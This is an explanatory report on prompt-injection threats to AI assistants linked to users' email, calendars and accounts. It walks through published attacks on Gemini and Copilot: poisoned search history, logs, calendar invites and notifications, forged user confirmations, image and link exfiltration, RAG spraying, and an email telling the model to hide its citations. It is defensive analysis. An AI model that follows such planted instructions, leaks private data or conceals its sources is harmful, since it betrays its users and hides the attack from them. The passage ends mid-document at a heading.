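# Securing every component of an AI assistant that can read a user's email, search history and accounts

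## What the platform consists of and how data can leave it

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to hold a conversation and follow requests in ordinary language. The first popular assistants worked only with what the user typed. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT now also read their users' email, calendars, files and search history, keep notes from earlier conversations, and take actions such as drafting a reply or opening a web page. An assistant that carries out several such actions on its own is often called an agent.

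Each of these products is a platform made up of many separately built components, including the language model, the link to the mailbox, the screen that shows the answer and the store of credentials. An attacker who wants a user's private data needs a component that lets their input in and one that lets the data out. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is usually called exfiltration.

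### What people connect, and how many do

Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Chat, Search, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Google Wallet among the services a user can connect to Gemini, and cautions that the shared data may touch on race, religion or health. Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026) reports that since November 2026 Gemini can read bank accounts through Google Wallet, though it cannot move money. ChatGPT has had a similar read-only link since May 2026, covering more than 12,000 financial institutions, according to the Swedish article *Gör inte AI till din personliga bankrådgivare, varnar experter* in Dagens PS. A user can also connect several accounts of one kind. *I connected multiple Gmail accounts to ChatGPT* (Singh, 2026) describes running four inboxes, work and personal, from one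 assistant. Users have a strong incentive to connect more, because agents work better with more personal data, according to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026).

Good figures on how many people have made these connections are scarce. The most direct ones come from a 2026 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the survey found that consumers had given agents access to their email (36%), cloud storage (29%), calendars (27%) and financial accounts (20%). TechRadar does not say which group the percentages refer to, so they may describe only people who already use agents.

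Other surveys asked what people would be willing to do, and found lower numbers for email and financial accounts. The fraud-prevention company SEON questioned 2,026 US adults in October 2026. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 34% would share calendar access with an agent and 15% would share financial information. The security company Thales questioned 14,300 consumers in several countries. Of these, 13% would let an AI helper read and answer their email, and 7% would let it move money between accounts, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Meta și OpenAI vor ca agenții AI să-ți gestioneze viața digitală*. More people had opened their financial accounts in one survey than would agree to in another, most likely because the surveys questioned different groups of people. The sponsors also have different interests, since Menlo benefits if adoption looks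 fast, while SEON and Thales sell protection to companies whose customers are worried.

PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt*, which draws on 31,447 survey responses up to September 2026, describes a growing number of US consumers who link assistants to bank and card accounts, but doesn't give the share who do. Meta has a figure for total users of its agent Muse, which gained over 10 million in the US and Canada within two months of its September 2026 launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. The article also reports that Mark Zuckerberg named connecting email and calendars as one of the common uses after shopping. If one in ten of those users connected an inbox, Muse would have access to over a million inboxes.

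### One request, step by step

An assistant can summarise a user's email only if the user has already given it access, perhaps months earlier. To connect Gmail to ChatGPT, for example, the user picks Gmail in the settings, signs in to Google and approves a set of permissions, as Letem světem Applem's Czech article *ChatGPT dostal skvělou novinku pro každého, kdo používá více Google účtů* (2026) describes. Google then issues an access token, a credential that lets the assistant's platform act for the user without the user's password. The token's scope is the list of things it allows, such as reading mail, or reading and sending it. The platform keeps the token in a credential store and can usually renew it without asking the user again. A thief who copies the token can do whatever its scope allows without going through the model.

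The connector links the assistant to the outside account. It presents the token to Gmail and fetches messages. These messages cross a trust boundary, a line where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Anyone can send the user an email, and once the connector has fetched that email, it sits inside the platform next to the user's own words.

Retrieval is the step that finds the messages relevant to the request and puts them before the model. For "this morning" a filter on the date will do. For a question like "what did we agree with the landlord?" retrieval searches by meaning, and an outsider who guesses what the user will ask can write an email that is likely to turn up. Many platforms add an injection classifier near this point, a separate model that tries to spot and block text written to manipulate the assistant. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft's Copilot,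 got past the classifier, retrieval and the display in turn, as Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains. (Its public identifier is CVE-2025-32711; a CVE is the entry for a known security flaw in a shared international list.)

The model now receives one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the emails and usually some notes from memory. It only writes more text in return. It has no network connection of its own, so data leaves only when another component acts on what the model has written.

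That output may include a request to use a tool, which is a function the platform runs for the model, such as searching the web, opening a page, sending a message or adding a calendar event. Another common tool runs programs in a code container, an isolated environment that is meant to have no open connection to the internet. Many platforms make these tools available even for a plain summary, which needs none of them.

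Memory holds facts and preferences that the assistant stores, separately from the user's accounts, and reads again in later conversations. In Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, a columnist who tried several agents warns that users leaving such a service need to wipe the agent's memory as well as disconnect mail and calendar. An attacker can also exploit memory by sending an email that gets the assistant to store a false note, which keeps influencing the assistant after the user deletes the email.

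The display turns the model's text into what the user sees, with headings, links and sometimes pictures. If an answer includes an image on an outside server, the user's browser requests that image by its web address. The address can include extra text, which whoever runs the server can read. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click on it.

The logs record requests, errors and often the content that passed through, and people and other assistants later read them. In 2025 the security company Tenable showed that a stranger could write text into a cloud service's logs just by visiting the service, and that a Google assistant would later read that text while summarising the logs.

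For the email summary, the access each component gives comes out roughly as follows.

| Component | Who can put something into it | What it can reach | Where it can send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential store | The user at login, and the service that issues the token | Every account whose token it holds | The connectors |
| Connector | Anyone who can email the user | The mailbox, within the token's scope | Retrieval; other people's inboxes, if the scope includes sending |
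| Retrieval | Senders of email, through the text they write | All messages the connector can fetch | The model |
| Model | The developer, the user, and the sender of any retrieved email | Everything in the current conversation | Tools, memory, display |
| Tools and code container | The model, and so anyone who can steer it | The web, connected accounts, the user's files | Any server or person the tool can contact |
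| Memory | The user, and the model during a conversation | Notes from earlier conversations | Every later conversation |
| Display | The model | The finished answer and the user's browser | Servers that host images; linked sites after a click |
| Logs | Every component, and outsiders whose visits a service records | Copies of requests, emails and answers | Staff, monitoring services, other assistants |

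The entries about who can write and where data can go describe the platform's attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out of it. Few of these entries concern the model directly.

### Why the model follows a stranger's email

Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that the model follows as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives inside content the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker never talks to the assistant. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

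Databases have a good remedy for that older attack. The program sends the command and the visitor's text through separate channels, and the database never executes the text. Language models have no dependable equivalent. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything the model reads is joined into a single sequence, and that the model cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. The developer can label the email as mere content, but the label is more text in the same sequence, and the model may not give it the weight the developer intended. The ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, wherever they appear, is also what makes the model useful.

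Training and classifiers lower the success rate of attacks, but Willison argues that this is a poor standard for security, where catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade. If a classifier has a 95% chance of blocking each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty malicious emails gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance could be higher or lower. An attacker can learn from what fails, but a run of blocked emails may alert the operator.

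Willison bases his case more on experience with products than on experiments. The list in that 2025 post includes fourteen such flaws, in products of nearly every large AI company, from April 2023 to February 2025. A 2026 test also supports his case. Researchers at Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to an inbox connected to the agent Manus. They concluded that the agent had begun to carry out the instructions before a separate safety mechanism interrupted it. According to TechRadar, when they disguised the instructions in an unusual encoding, the agent decoded the text and ran it as a program on its own server, and the warning to the user came afterwards. The flaw has since been fixed.

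### A deputy with all of its user's rights

A model that takes instructions from strangers is dangerous because of what it has permission to do. Computer security called this the "confused deputy" problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose the file where it wrote debugging notes, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

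A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. No access check failed at Tymshare. The user had no right to the billing file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights. Similarly, when the email assistant requests last year's bank messages, Gmail receives a valid token and a permitted request. Nothing in the request shows that it originated in a stranger's email and not with the user. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the software security company Semgrep, applies Hardy's story to AI agents and recommends Hardy's remedy, known as capabilities. Under this approach, whoever makes a request must supply the specific permission it needs, so that the deputy cannot fall back on its own broader rights.

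*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. Summarizing this morning's email requires read access to a few hours of mail for a few seconds. A typical connection grants much more, such as access to the whole mailbox for as long as the user leaves the connection in place. Least privilege does not stop the assistant from becoming a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its access, but it limits the harm that can result. Even the strictest limits would leave this morning's email exposed, and that email is private.

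### Three conditions for a leak

According to Willison, an attacker needs an assistant that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The email summary can easily have all three. Suppose an attacker sends the user an email that instructs the assistant to find the latest message from the bank and place its contents in the address of an image. When the user later asks for the summary, the connector fetches the hostile email with the others, the model follows its instructions, the display loads the image, and the attacker's server records the bank's message. This attack is zero-click because the user only has to use the assistant as usual. If the display showed a link instead of the image, the user would have to click it, and the attack would be one-click.

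The platform could prevent the leak by giving the hostile message to a model that has no access to the user's other mail or memory, either directly or through tools. The model might still follow the message's instructions, but it could only send the attacker the attacker's own text.

Another defence is to remove the untrusted content. If retrieval passes on only messages from senders the user has approved, a hostile email from a stranger never reaches the model. The major drawback is that the user also wanted summaries of mail from strangers. Hostile messages can still get through if an approved colleague forwards one or loses control of an account.

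Another defence is to close the routes by which data can leave. The display then shows plain text without outside images or links, the connector cannot send anything, the model has no web tool, and the platform stores nothing in memory. The model still reads the attacker's instructions next to the bank's message and may well produce a strange summary, but only the user sees it. This stops automatic theft, but a manipulated summary can still tell the user to ring a false support number, and a user who believes it may give the attacker the data.

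According to Willison, vendors usually fix a reported flaw in this last way, by closing the exit that the attack used. This limits the assistant much less than closing every exit would, and it does not depend on the model's judgement, but it stops the next attack only if no other exit is open. Users may also bring the three conditions together themselves, for example by combining a mail connector from one company with a web tool from another, and neither company can see the whole setup. Sometimes a single connector meets all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that could read public comments from anyone, open private projects and publish changes.

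Even a vendor that builds every component itself can overlook a way for data to leave. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) recommends treating every input as a possible way in and every output as a possible way out, where an output is anything that causes data to move, whether or not the user sees it. Google had already restricted images and links in Gemini's answers when Tenable tested it, but the researchers still got a user's saved information out through the browsing tool. Requesting a page from an outside server sends that server the page's address, and the address contained the private data.

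## Google Gemini: search history, logs, calendar invitations and phone notifications

The browsing flaw was one of three that Tenable published on 30 September 2025. The other two involved the user's search history and the logs of services running on Google's cloud, both of which Gemini read. Google had fixed all three by then. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* points out that the attacks needed little or no deception of the victim.

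### Searches the user never made

Gemini could use a person's past Google searches to adapt its answers. An attacker could add searches to that history without logging in to the person's account, because a web page can send a visitor's browser to another address, including a Google search. Tenable built a page whose script made the visitor's browser submit the attacker's searches, and Google recorded them in the visitor's history alongside the real ones.

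Some of these searches were instructions to Gemini. When the victim next used the personalised version, the model read the search history and followed the instructions. It looked up the victim's location and saved information (facts about the victim that Gemini keeps in memory) and put both in the URL of a link in its answer. If the victim clicked the link, the attacker's server received the data.

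The attack needed that click because Google had already stopped Gemini from displaying images from outside servers, which would have sent the data automatically. Google had also restricted links. Tenable saw Gemini reroute them through a Google address, cut off suspicious answers and sometimes refuse to answer. The demonstration still produced a working link that contained the user's data, so the link restrictions evidently had a gap.

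Google lacked a way to separate searches a user had typed from those a web page had submitted. Tenable blames the model's inability to tell them apart, which would be expected if the model sees only the text of each query. Google might find it easier to distinguish them when it records the search, because it may still know how the browser reached the search page.

Google fixed the flaw by rolling the model back to an earlier version. Tenable's formal advisory, *Gemini Search Personalization Model*, rates the risk as medium. According to its timeline, Tenable reported the flaw on 4 April 2025, and Google paid a bounty six days later. On 10 July Google was still working on a fix, and it twice asked Tenable to postpone publication. Tenable published the advisory on 25 July, sixteen weeks after reporting the flaw.

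### Log entries written by strangers

Tenable's log test targeted Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps people who run services on Google's cloud, for instance by explaining log entries. Tenable put its text in the field of a web request where the visitor's browser identifies itself. The sender can write anything in this field, and a public service copies it into its logs, so Tenable needed no account or password.

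When a mock victim asked Gemini to explain such an entry, the answer included the attacker's message and a link to a fake login page. The interface showed the original log text only if the user expanded a details section, so an administrator could easily miss where the message had come from.

The administrator's judgement was the only protection left at this point, since the attacker gained nothing until the administrator followed the link and typed in a password. Google's restrictions on links in Gemini's answers did not stop Cloud Assist from displaying one. Tenable also describes a worse variant that it did not carry out. Cloud Assist has permission to list a customer's cloud resources, so an attacker could plant an instruction to list the badly configured ones and put that list into the link's address. The attacker could send the same request to many public services without choosing a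 target.

Google changed the display so that log summaries no longer contain working links, which blocks the route Tenable used to get data out. The change does not stop a stranger's text from reaching the model, which could still repeat a false warning to an administrator who trusts it.

### A page request that carried data out

The restrictions on images and links did not cover the browsing tool, but Gemini at first refused to send the saved information to an outside site because the request looked malicious. The researchers then used the feature that shows users the model's reasoning to learn how Gemini calls the browsing tool internally. A request written in that form succeeded.

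Gemini had no fixed rule about what a page request could contain or where it could go. The model determined both, depending on how the attacker phrased the request. If the attacker had combined the page-fetching tool with instructions planted in the search history, the user would not have needed to click a link, because Gemini fetched the page without showing one.

Google told Tenable that it now prevents browsing from leaking data after an indirect injection, but did not explain how. Google's later *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes rules outside the model that restrict which addresses Gemini can open or pass information to. Google says it uses these rules because no detector catches every injection. The wording of an attacker's request doesn't affect what the rules allow, but they can still be too loose.

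### Calendar invitations that set off actions

Tenable's attacks extracted information or put false links in front of the user. The attacks in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) made Gemini act on the user's behalf. The researchers tested them on their own accounts, using Gemini on the web, Gemini on the phone and Google Assistant. They put their instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document, so an attacker needed to know only the victim's email address. The attack began when the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events or new mail. The paper calls this a "half-click" attack because the victim has to ask, but most people check their calendar or mail several times a day.

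Google had designed Gemini with this kind of danger in mind. A central model plans the work and hands it to specialised agents, such as one for Calendar and one for Google Home, which controls lights, heating and other devices. Only the central model can start an agent, and each agent's working text stays separate, with only its answer returned. The Calendar agent therefore cannot open a window. But its answer included the titles of the user's events, and one of those titles was the attacker's text, so the attacker's instructions reached the central model, which had authority over all the agents.

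Gemini also had a safeguard that stopped outside text from immediately triggering an unrelated agent. The researchers got around it with delayed tool invocation, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had first demonstrated against Gemini in February 2024. The planted text told the model to act only after the user's next message, which could be as short as "thanks". Because the action then followed a message from the user, the safeguard evidently no longer connected it with the invitation.

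In this way the researchers opened the windows of an apartment, turned on its boiler and lights, deleted calendar events, and started a Zoom call that filmed the user. They also sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The attacks that launched other apps, such as Zoom or the browser, worked only on Android, where Gemini has permission to open them.

The paper rates fourteen scenarios by a method adapted from a security standard for cars. The impact of a scenario is the highest of four scores: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, for things like the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker needs. The paper then estimates the risk again, assuming Google had adopted a set of defences proposed in the paper.

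| Scenario | Risk without the defences | Estimated risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Filming the user over Zoom; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details; phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive messages; turning on the boiler; switching the lights; locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam; deleting or adding events; downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
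| Disinformation stored in memory | Low | Very low |

The paper reports that 73% of the threats are rated high or worse. Ten of fourteen is 71%, and the figures probably differ because the paper lists the Zoom attack twice, once by invitation and once by email. The researchers did not carry out every scenario themselves. They rely on Rehberger's earlier work for disinformation in memory, and they infer that the worm would work from their success in stealing emails.

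The attacks score highly on likelihood because they are easy to carry out. A typical one gets full marks for equipment, timing and preparation, and 2 out of 3 for skill, prior knowledge and user involvement. The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 at which the scale reaches "very likely". With the defences in place, the paper assumes that an attacker would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. That lowers the average to 1.17, just under the 1.2 upper limit for "unlikely". The paper does not test the defences, so the right-hand column is a reasoned guess, and a small change in one assumption would alter much of it. For example, if preparation took weeks instead of months, the average would rise to 1.33, and the four critical scenarios would drop only to "high".

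### Google's response, and who can reach a calendar

The researchers informed Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement reprinted in the paper, Google called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had carried out most of them on the live product. Google expanded its requirements for user confirmation, tightened its checks on web addresses and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It also reran the original attacks with many variations and declared the defences robust, but its statement includes no success rates. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, said in WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws.

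Wen also objected that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to a calendar. They replied that some of their attacks arrived by email or shared document. The paper adds that the filter for unknown senders may let through people who have already been in touch with the victim. Several of the attackers it describes are people the victim knows, such as a boss or spouse who wants to find out where the victim is.

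Criminals have since shown that a known sender is weak protection. From August 2026 a group sent false meeting invitations through Google Calendar, many of them from hijacked accounts at organisations the recipients already dealt with. In one month the security company Material Security blocked more than 68,000 of these messages and identified over 8,500 compromised addresses, according to Mondo's Bosnian article *Prevara koja kruži internetom*. This was ordinary phishing, in which people clicked a link and logged in on a false page. It involved no instructions to an assistant, but it used the same delivery route and had real victims.

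### A new event as a way out

In January 2026 the security company Miggo published an attack that used the calendar both to give Gemini malicious instructions and to extract the user's data. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) explains that the attacker sent an invitation with instructions in the description, which had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about the schedule. Gemini then read the invitation along with the other entries, summarised the user's private meetings and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the user saw only a harmless answer, while in many company calendars the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

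Calendar's privacy settings would have stopped the attacker from viewing those meetings directly. But Gemini had the user's permission to read them and to create events, so Calendar treated each step as legitimate. This is another confused deputy attack, with the calendar in place of an outside server. Detection failed because users often ask for meeting summaries and new events, and the instructions looked plausible until Gemini carried them out with the user's rights. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

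Few people would have expected a new calendar event to leak data, but other people may be able to read its description. Nassi and colleagues had shown that an invitation could make Gemini add or delete events, and they rated the effect on privacy as negligible. That rating is fair if the worst result is a missed appointment, but it ignores what an event might contain and who might read it. Google seems to have seen the risk in a similar way. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025) gives deleting an event as its example of an action that may require the user's confirmation. Adding an event looks harmless because it destroys nothing.

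### The notification attack and the failed approval step

Or Yair, who co-wrote the invitation paper, then found a way past Google's new defences. He reported it to Google on 17 August 2025, the month the team presented its calendar attacks at a security conference. Google confirmed on 14 November that it had dealt with the problem, and Yair's employer, SafeBreach, published the work as *Gemini's Secret Affair* on 3 June 2026.

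The attack used phone notifications. On Android, Gemini can read out incoming messages from WhatsApp, Slack, SMS and similar apps, and Yair found that it could follow instructions in their text. Anyone who could make a notification appear on the phone could therefore give the assistant instructions. Even without tools, an attacker could change what Gemini told the user. Yair made it announce a false message from the victim's manager asking for documents. He could also attribute a false message to whichever real sender came first among the notifications, so an attacker didn't need to know the victim's contacts. People tend to have notifications read aloud when they can't look at the phone, for example while driving, so they are unlikely to check.

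Opening a window or starting an app was harder, because Google had blocked the delayed technique. Gemini refused every time Yair planted an instruction to act on a later "yes" or "thanks". It acted only if it had asked the user whether to open the window and the user had said yes. Yair inferred from these trials that a security check compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply and allowed the action if the reply made sense as an answer. Google has not published the design.

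The check was reliable only if the user had noticed and understood everything Gemini output, and Yair's attack exploited this. The planted text made Gemini output the real question in a form the victim would miss, along with a harmless question the victim would hear and answer. In one version, the real question was in a language the victim did not speak, which sounded like a glitch. In the other, it appeared only as text on the screen, in a kind of link that the voice does not read aloud. When the victim said yes to the harmless question, the check found a question about the window followed by a yes in the conversation, and let the action go ahead.

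SafeBreach calls this "fake context alignment". It suits voice assistants because they open the microphone after asking a question and people answer out of habit. Yair used it to control windows, lights and a boiler. He also got Gemini to open Zoom, join a meeting and transmit video. Gemini checked only the address it received against Google's list of dangerous sites, then followed that site's redirection to the app without asking. In this test, Yair simulated the redirecting site on the device.

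Yair's earlier calendar attacks had failed to store anything in Gemini's long-term memory or schedule a recurring task, apparently because Google protected those functions more strictly. The false consent got past this protection because the permission check relied on the user's agreement, which the attacker had forged. Gemini then saved a false name for the victim and set up a daily task to read the victim's recent messages. Because the memory belongs to the user's account, a notification on the phone could also affect Gemini on that person's computer or smart speaker. Rehberger and others have also poisoned ChatGPT's memory, by different routes.

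The second set of ratings in the invitation paper was based on the assumption that getting past good defences would take a cluster of processors and inside knowledge. Yair, who co-wrote the paper, got past Google's by trial and error, without knowing how the check worked. This counts against the assumption, but the comparison is imperfect, because Google did not adopt exactly the set of defences that the paper had scored, and Yair is much more skilled than most attackers.

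The fix Google confirmed was an improvement to the classifier that filters incoming content. SafeBreach does not mention any change to how the system connects a "yes" with a question. If Google changed only the classifier, the approval step still depended on that filter. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the notification attack outside the research, and SafeBreach lists no CVE. Users did not need to install an update, because the change was on Google's servers. Those who would rather not depend on it can disconnect the Utilities app in Gemini's settings or withdraw the Google app's permission to read notifications.

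### What asking the user can secure

A confirmation is meant to show that a request comes from the user, which is the evidence missing in a confused-deputy attack. A planted instruction to delete Saturday's appointments fails if Gemini lists the appointments and asks the user, who says no. Confirmations work best for actions that are rare, serious and easy to describe, like unlocking a door or sending money. They also work even if no classifier has noticed the attack.

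Evidence of a user's consent is only as reliable as the channel it comes through. In Yair's attack, the question and the record of what Gemini had asked both came from the model, which the attacker was steering. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation among Google's deterministic defences, which follow fixed rules. A fixed rule can guarantee that the platform asks, but not that the user understands the question if the model writes it. It would be safer for ordinary program code to write the question, name the exact action and its target, and present it in the form the user is following, which for a driver means speech. The answer should then authorise only that action, because people say "yes" to so many things that the word alone is poor evidence of consent.

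A well-designed confirmation prompt protects only the actions that trigger it. Fetching a web page and creating a calendar event did not seem to need approval, and data leaked through both. Asking for approval of every action would not solve this, because users would soon stop reading the prompts. Google acknowledges this in its account of its defences, where it says that Gemini should not interrupt the user during routine research. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and attackers will look for ways to exploit the rest.

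The content of a confirmation request matters as much as its timing. If Gemini had only asked whether to create an event with a given title, many users in the position of Miggo's victim would have agreed. To spot the attack, they would have needed to see the event's description, which contained a summary of their private meetings, and the list of people who could read it. Confirmation also doesn't help when the attacker wants the user to act. If a driver hears a false message from a manager and later uploads the documents, Gemini has taken no action for the driver to approve.

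Nassi and colleagues are wary of leaving defence to users, most of whom do not know what the permissions they grant involve. They therefore left one of their own suggestions, a countdown during which the user can cancel an action, out of their estimates. They still want assistants to ask for confirmation in more situations, such as before an operation that involves outside data, or before each tool an agent uses after the first in one run. They also propose that the assistant work out its response to a request twice, with and without the outside content, and ask the user only if the outcomes differ. This would catch an invitation that makes Gemini open a window, but it would take extra computing power and raise a question whenever the outside content is supposed to decide the action, as when a user asks Gemini to add the dates in an email to the calendar. Finally, they want assistants to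 report what they have done and offer to reverse it, which helps with an opened window or a deleted event but cannot bring back data that has already been sent out.

Google has moved towards comparing actions with requests. In its newer account, it describes a separate component, the Action Safety Agent, that runs just before Gemini changes something on a website or in a connected app. The component looks at the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the proposed action. If the consequences are serious, it asks for explicit confirmation, even if the user has chosen to always allow that tool. Checking against the original request is more likely to stop the notification attack than checking only the last exchange, because a user who asked to hear their messages did not ask to open a window. This protection depends largely on whether a spoken yes in the middle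 of the conversation counts as a new request, which Google does not explain.

Businesses that build their own agents on Google's platform can use a similar check, available as a preview since November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) explains that a language model compares each proposed action with the user's request and with rules the company writes in plain language. In Google's example, a planning document contains hidden text that tells a finance team's agent to delete draft files. The check blocks the deletion without asking anyone for approval, because the user never requested it. Google warns that the model's verdicts may vary, and advises companies to try the check without enforcement first and to keep their other controls. The check also skips responses that the agent streams as it writes them.

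For some steps, Google avoids having to interpret the user's consent by having the user carry out the step. When Gemini reaches a login page, it stops and hands the browser to the user, who sees the real page, signs in and hands the browser back. But this only works if the user is looking at a screen, so it doesn't suit the drivers Yair had in mind.

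## Microsoft Copilot: five chains of flaws in eighteen months

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for two assistants that read different data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, answers an employee's questions from company email, Teams chats, calendars and any files the employee can open in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services. Copilot Personal, the consumer version, draws on the user's past conversations, its memory of the user and, if the user connects them, Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive.

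Between June 2025 and December 2026, two groups of researchers published five attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak extracted data from the workplace version, while Reprompt and CoSnitch worked on the consumer version. Each attack chained several flaws because Microsoft had more than one control in place.

### Four controls and one email

Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, had a working version of the EchoLeak attack in January 2025. The attacker sends an employee an email, which the employee does not have to open. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot may retrieve the email along with internal documents and pass them to the model. The model then follows the instructions in the email and writes private data into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image,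 it sends out that address, including the data. Microsoft had four controls that could have stopped or exposed the attack, and Aim Labs describes how each one failed.

Microsoft calls its injection classifier an XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) classifier. It let Aim Labs' email through because the email was worded as a request to the recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, that the classifier would have flagged a message that openly gave Copilot orders. But a request for documents reads much the same whether it is meant for a colleague or a model, so a classifier strict enough to block this email would also block a lot of ordinary business mail. Aim Labs attributes the failure partly to a shortage of real injections to train classifiers on.

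Microsoft also used a filter to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures that allows more than one way of writing a link. The filter recognised only the most common way, but the display, a separate component, turned the others into working links too. The same gap existed for images, which made the attack zero-click, meaning it worked without the user clicking anything. Microsoft could have avoided the mismatch by checking the finished page, after the display had converted the Markdown.

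The browser then blocked Aim Labs' first image. A website can give the browser a content security policy, which can list the servers from which the page may load images, and the attacker's server was not on Microsoft's list. The researchers therefore searched the list for a server that would pass a request on. Eleven of its 29 different entries covered whole families of addresses, including those of SharePoint, Teams and Bing. A SharePoint function would fetch outside content, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams preview function fetched whatever address appeared in the request and required no action from the victim. So the browser sent its image request to Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the private data in the address.

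Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer, which might have led a suspicious employee back to the email. But the model writes those citations itself, and the email included an instruction to omit the email from them for compliance reasons. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. A list of sources is more trustworthy if the retrieval component produces it, because that component can record which messages it passed to the model and does not follow instructions in them.

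Microsoft began repairs by April 2025, finished them on its own servers in May, and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. It told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. Aim Labs believes that neither settings nor user caution could have prevented the attack.

Both accounts describe EchoLeak as a first, but that claim needs some qualification because Willison's list of leaks in AI products goes back to April 2023. Aim Labs argues that the earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or file, or could reach only a narrow range of data. Reddy and Gujral's title refers to a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that the attack targeted a real product, but as far as anyone knows, only researchers ever ran it.

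### How the email reached the model, and what it reached from there

The attacker cannot choose the employee's question, so the attack needs Copilot to retrieve the email for many different questions. Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's retrieval works, but Aim Labs assumed that it searches by meaning. In such a system, an embedding model converts each piece of text into a point in a mathematical space, and the system retrieves the pieces whose points are closest to the question's. A short email becomes a single point, close to only a few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a very long email that the system would split into pieces. Each section had a heading on a common workplace subject, such as leave or training new staff, and contained the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Aim Labs gives no success rate.

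The researchers call this RAG spraying, after retrieval-augmented generation, the term for answering from retrieved documents. They also considered a subtler version, which adds a few random characters to a text or swaps some letters. A language model can still read the altered text, but the changes may move it a long way in the embedding space. In a trial with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means the points lie in exactly the same direction. That was lower than the model's score for a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. Aim Labs could not tailor such changes to Copilot because Microsoft kept its embedding model secret, but RAG spraying worked without that knowledge.

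Once the email was in the model's context, its instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive item from everything else there, including internal documents and earlier messages. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model), in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The model is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

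Aim Labs wants a narrower term than "prompt injection" because narrow terms have helped engineers defend against older flaws. Buffer overflows are a broad family of errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once engineers had singled out those that occur in one region of memory, the stack, they could design a check for them. A defence against scope violations would likewise look for outside text that refers to data beyond itself. This is a better target than hostile-sounding language, because an attacker can change the wording but has to refer to the private data somehow to steal it.

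Honest emails do this too. A supplier may ask the recipient to compare a quote with last year's contract, and the employee may want Copilot to do it. The supplier's request differs from the attack mainly in what the employee asked for, so the defence has to take that into account. Reddy and Gujral propose separating outside email from internal documents in the model's input, with a label telling the model to ignore any commands in the email. They mention that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some settings. These options separate outside email more reliably than a label does, but companies that use them lose answers that depend on a customer's email.

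### Links that ran a stranger's request

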